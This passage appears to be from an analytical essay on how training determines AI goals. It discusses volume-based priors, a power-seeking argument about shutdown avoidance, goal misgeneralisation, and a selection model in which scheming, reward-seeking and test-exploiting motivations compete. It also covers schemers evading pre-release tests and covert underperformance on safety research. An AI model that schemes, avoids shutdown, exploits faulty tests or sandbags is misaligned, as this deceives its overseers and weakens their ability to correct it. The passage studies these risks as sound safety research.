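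Total volume can also be infinite. In the tiny network, multiplying w and b by the same positive number never changes the function, so each function occupies an infinite wedge. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found the same problem in real networks. Some pixels are blank in every image of a test set, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the answers.

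In the dispute over scheming, Belrose suggested weighting each region by the distribution of starting weights. This solves the problem, and developers have to specify that distribution to train the network at all. The distribution still affects the answer. If we triple the spread of w in the tiny network and leave b alone, the probability of copying the input rises from 12.5% to 19.9%. But this is no longer an arbitrary choice of description, because networks initialized that way really will copy the input more often.

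The optimiser matters too, because it determines where training goes from each starting point. The full training-induced measure is therefore

P(f after training) = probability that the starting weights, the data order and the optimiser lead to f.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, may partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. This might explain why such optimisers learn faster but often do worse on new data. If they are right, two companies that train the same network on the same data could get different distributions over goals by using different optimisers.

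Scherlis and Belrose also tried to measure the volume around a real language model, Pythia 31M, which is tiny by modern standards. They estimated that a random draw from its starting distribution has about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model, which means that ordinary training supplies about 1.2 billion bits of selection. It is more useful to compare networks that do equally well in training. Among these, they found that networks that did badly on new data had smaller volumes around them.

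They don't think training picks weights exactly in proportion to their starting probability. They prefer the weaker claim that this holds between separate regions of good weights but not within each one.

Even on this weaker claim, measuring the region around one network wouldn't be enough to compare schemers with other models. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes that small regions can matter if there are many of them. Suppose all trustworthy models lie in one region, while schemers occupy 1,000 separate regions, each a hundredth of the size. Schemers then have ten times the total volume, although any single schemer looks much less likely than a trustworthy model. Researchers would also have to count the regions, and nobody has a method for doing this with schemers.

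### Counting the goals that fit the training data

Even a perfect distribution over functions would not determine which goals training produces, because a function describes what a network does, and several goals might explain the same behavior. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) assume that an agent learns a reward function during training, and that this function may differ from the one its developers used. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were the best available.

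Next, they put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that none of the states it can reach from there came up in training. The rewards of those states don't affect whether a goal fits the training data, so we can swap them freely and the goal will still fit.

The rest of the argument uses retargetability. Suppose the agent can reach n states that it can return to repeatedly. It can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for any of these states many times. If rewards are never negative and the discount rate is close enough to 1, shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is higher than that of each of the n states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with that of any one of these states then makes avoiding shutdown the best choice. Each goal that favours shutdown allows n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible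 goals favour avoiding shutdown.

For nine recurring states, the bound is 90%, the same figure as for an untrained agent with ten possible endings and a permutation-symmetric measure. Training has ruled out many goals, but none because of the rewards they give to the new states.

The true share can be much higher than the bound. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the agent can go straight to any of the nine states and stay there, and all ten rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Staying in a state forever is worth ten times as much as visiting it once, so shutdown is best only if its reward r is more than ten times each of the others. The probability of this is

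∫₀¹ (r/10)⁹ dr = 10⁻¹⁰.

In the earlier ten-state example, the agent kept collecting the reward for shutdown forever. This seemingly minor difference changes the answer from one in ten to one in ten billion.

Krakovna and Kramár list the assumptions they would like others to relax, including that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This assumption brings the measure back in, and there is good reason to doubt it. It treats the rewards of new states as unrelated to anything the agent learned about old ones, so the agent would have learned nothing it could apply elsewhere. In a 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues considered a comparable learner that picks evenly among all the functions that fit the training data. It did no better than chance on new inputs, while real networks did much better on simple targets.

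Trained agents will therefore probably carry something over from training to new situations. If developers often interrupted an agent in training and rewarded it for stopping, it might remain willing to stop, whereas an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks might keep a strong preference for finishing them. The n/(n + 1) result applies to neither agent, and we can't tell from the experiments on functions which one to expect.

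### Keys, chests and undetermined goals

In an older experiment, training left an agent's goal open. Thorstad recounts that Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in 2022 to open chests with keys. When they moved it to environments with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

In a simplified version, every chest needs its own key. One agent values only open chests, and another values keys and open chests equally. In a level with two keys and five chests, both should collect the two keys and open two chests. In a level with five keys and two chests, the first agent needs only two keys, but the second should collect all five. No amount of training on levels of the first kind can distinguish the two goals.

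In terms of probability, the odds between two goals after training are

odds before training × (chance of the observed behaviour under goal A ÷ chance under goal B).

If both goals produce the same behaviour in every training level, the fraction is 1, so the odds after training equal the odds before it. As with functions, these prior odds depend on the network, its starting weights and the optimiser. Adding a few levels with spare keys would change the fraction, much as moving the coin in a small share of episodes fixed the agent that always ran to the right.

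Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from such examples. The agents were very simple, and he expects the range of mistakes to narrow as systems become more capable and meet more varied situations. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, and it explained why that would be a mistake. He also told it to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give people tumours for the sake of research.

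Thorstad is right that a system that understands what people want has more ways to learn the intended goal. But a system can understand a goal without having it. A schemer and a trustworthy model would give the same answers to his questions, so the answers can't change the odds between them. They are better evidence against the simpler worry that an AI system will misunderstand its instructions.

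### A prior combined with selection

The behavioural selection model, proposed in 2025, describes how training might select among motivations. Here a motivation is a tendency to take actions the system expects to lead to some result, such as high reward or working code. A system can have several at once. Training strengthens a motivation if the actions it produces earn high reward, and weakens it if they don't. So to predict which motivations a system will end up with, we need to know how likely each one was to form and how well it does under selection.

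In the simplest version of the model, three kinds of motivation do as well as possible: reward-seeking, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one type of task and pleasing a grader in another, that together produce high-reward behaviour. The motivation that developers intended does slightly worse whenever the reward is flawed. For example, a coding assistant may earn more reward by exploiting a faulty test than by doing what the user asked.

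An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts interact. Suppose the intended motivation starts with 70% of the influence and the other three kinds with 10% each. The intended motivation passes up some reward, so its weight relative to the others falls by 5% in each round of training.

| Rounds of training | Intended motivation | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% |
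| 10 | 58% | 14% |
| 50 | 15% | 28% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 33% |

A small flaw in the reward can therefore overcome a favourable prior if selection continues for long enough. But the other three earn the same reward, so their relative shares depend entirely on the prior, however long training lasts. Real training doesn't adjust shares this neatly, and it may stop long before selection is complete. Current language models probably miss many ways of cheating because they never tried them in training, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text.

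In this model, the considerations from earlier sections all affect the prior. They are the number of goals that lead to scheming, the simplicity of those goals and the extra reasoning they require. We can't make a prediction from any of them until we combine it with the effects of selection. Even then, the prediction depends on the prior in exactly the cases where training can't select between the motivations.

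Developers also test systems before releasing them, which is a second round of selection. Suppose that 100 training runs produce 60 systems with the intended motivation, 30 reward-seekers and 10 schemers. If tests catch 27 of the reward-seekers but only 5 of the schemers, developers release 68 systems. Schemers fall from 10% of the trained systems to about 7% of the released ones, but their share of the badly motivated systems rises from a quarter to five-eighths. A measure over trained systems therefore differs from a measure over released systems.

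A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, defends the model as useful for the short to medium term but concedes that it omits an important possibility, that a capable system might reflect on and revise its own motivations. The order of events could also matter. If a system gets caught cheating a few times early on, it may never try again, even if a subtler form of cheating would have earned more reward. Two runs with the same prior and the same rewards could then develop different motivations because of what happened in the first few hours.

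### What training does to language models

Work on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, gives some evidence about which of two lessons a language model will learn when both fit the training data equally well. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can lead it to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. In 2025, Edward Turner (not the Turner who proved the power-seeking theorems), Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would fit the examples just as well, so the data don't explain why the broader change is more common.

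The researchers managed to produce the narrow version by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, and then compared it with the general version. The general version fitted the bad examples better for a given amount of change to the weights. It was also more stable. When the researchers disturbed the fine-tuned weights at random, the narrow version lost its fit to the examples faster, and when they removed the penalty and kept training, it drifted towards the general one.

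These two measurements resemble the comparisons of volume in small networks. A solution that requires a smaller change is closer to the starting point, and one that tolerates disturbance occupies a flatter region. But the starting point here is a model already trained on a great deal of human text, so the relevant measure is very different from one over random weights. The model may already have had a general concept of harmful behaviour that training could easily strengthen, whereas training had to construct the concept "harmful, but only about medicine". If so, how pretraining organises concepts partly determines which goals later training will produce. This could also help developers, because general honesty might likewise be easier to learn than honesty on one subject.

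A distribution is harder to learn about from a single trained model. Suppose a company found that its newest model did worse work on safety research than on other research, that the model's output didn't mention the difference, and that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning.

A single model that covertly underperforms would refute the claim that training never produces such models, but it would tell us much less about how often training does. Even if only 5% of similar training runs produced one, the first run could be among them. The behaviour's growth during reinforcement learning would suggest that something in that stage strengthened it, but successive versions from one run aren't independent samples, because they share the same starting weights and most of their training history. The company would have to repeat the training with different random seeds to estimate the frequency,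 and vary the rewards or the tasks to find the cause.

Repeating a training run a few times wouldn't settle much either. If ten independent runs produced no schemers, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would still be about 26%, because a process with that rate has a 5% chance of producing none in ten runs. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 runs without a schemer. A company may train its largest model only once, so it can't sample runs the way Mingard and colleagues could when they trained a small network a million times.

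Those figures also depend on our being able to recognise a schemer. Underperformance on safety research could come from a long-term goal, a moral objection to particular tasks, or a habit that certain words trigger. These causes would lead to different behaviour in other situations, but a measure over behaviour in one set of tests doesn't distinguish between them. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most existing methods describe how models behave in familiar kinds of situation, whereas we need evidence that can separate competing explanations of that behaviour. It warns that training might improve a model's scores on alignment tests without changing its underlying motivations.

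The best measurements come from systems very unlike the ones people worry about. The networks in the volume experiments sort images or compute yes-or-no functions, and they don't plan, use tools or detect that they are in training. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the bias towards simplicity that random weights already have. More capable systems may also be better at distinguishing tests from real use. If so, the frequencies researchers measure in weaker systems could be accurate and still be poor guides to what the same training methods will produce later.
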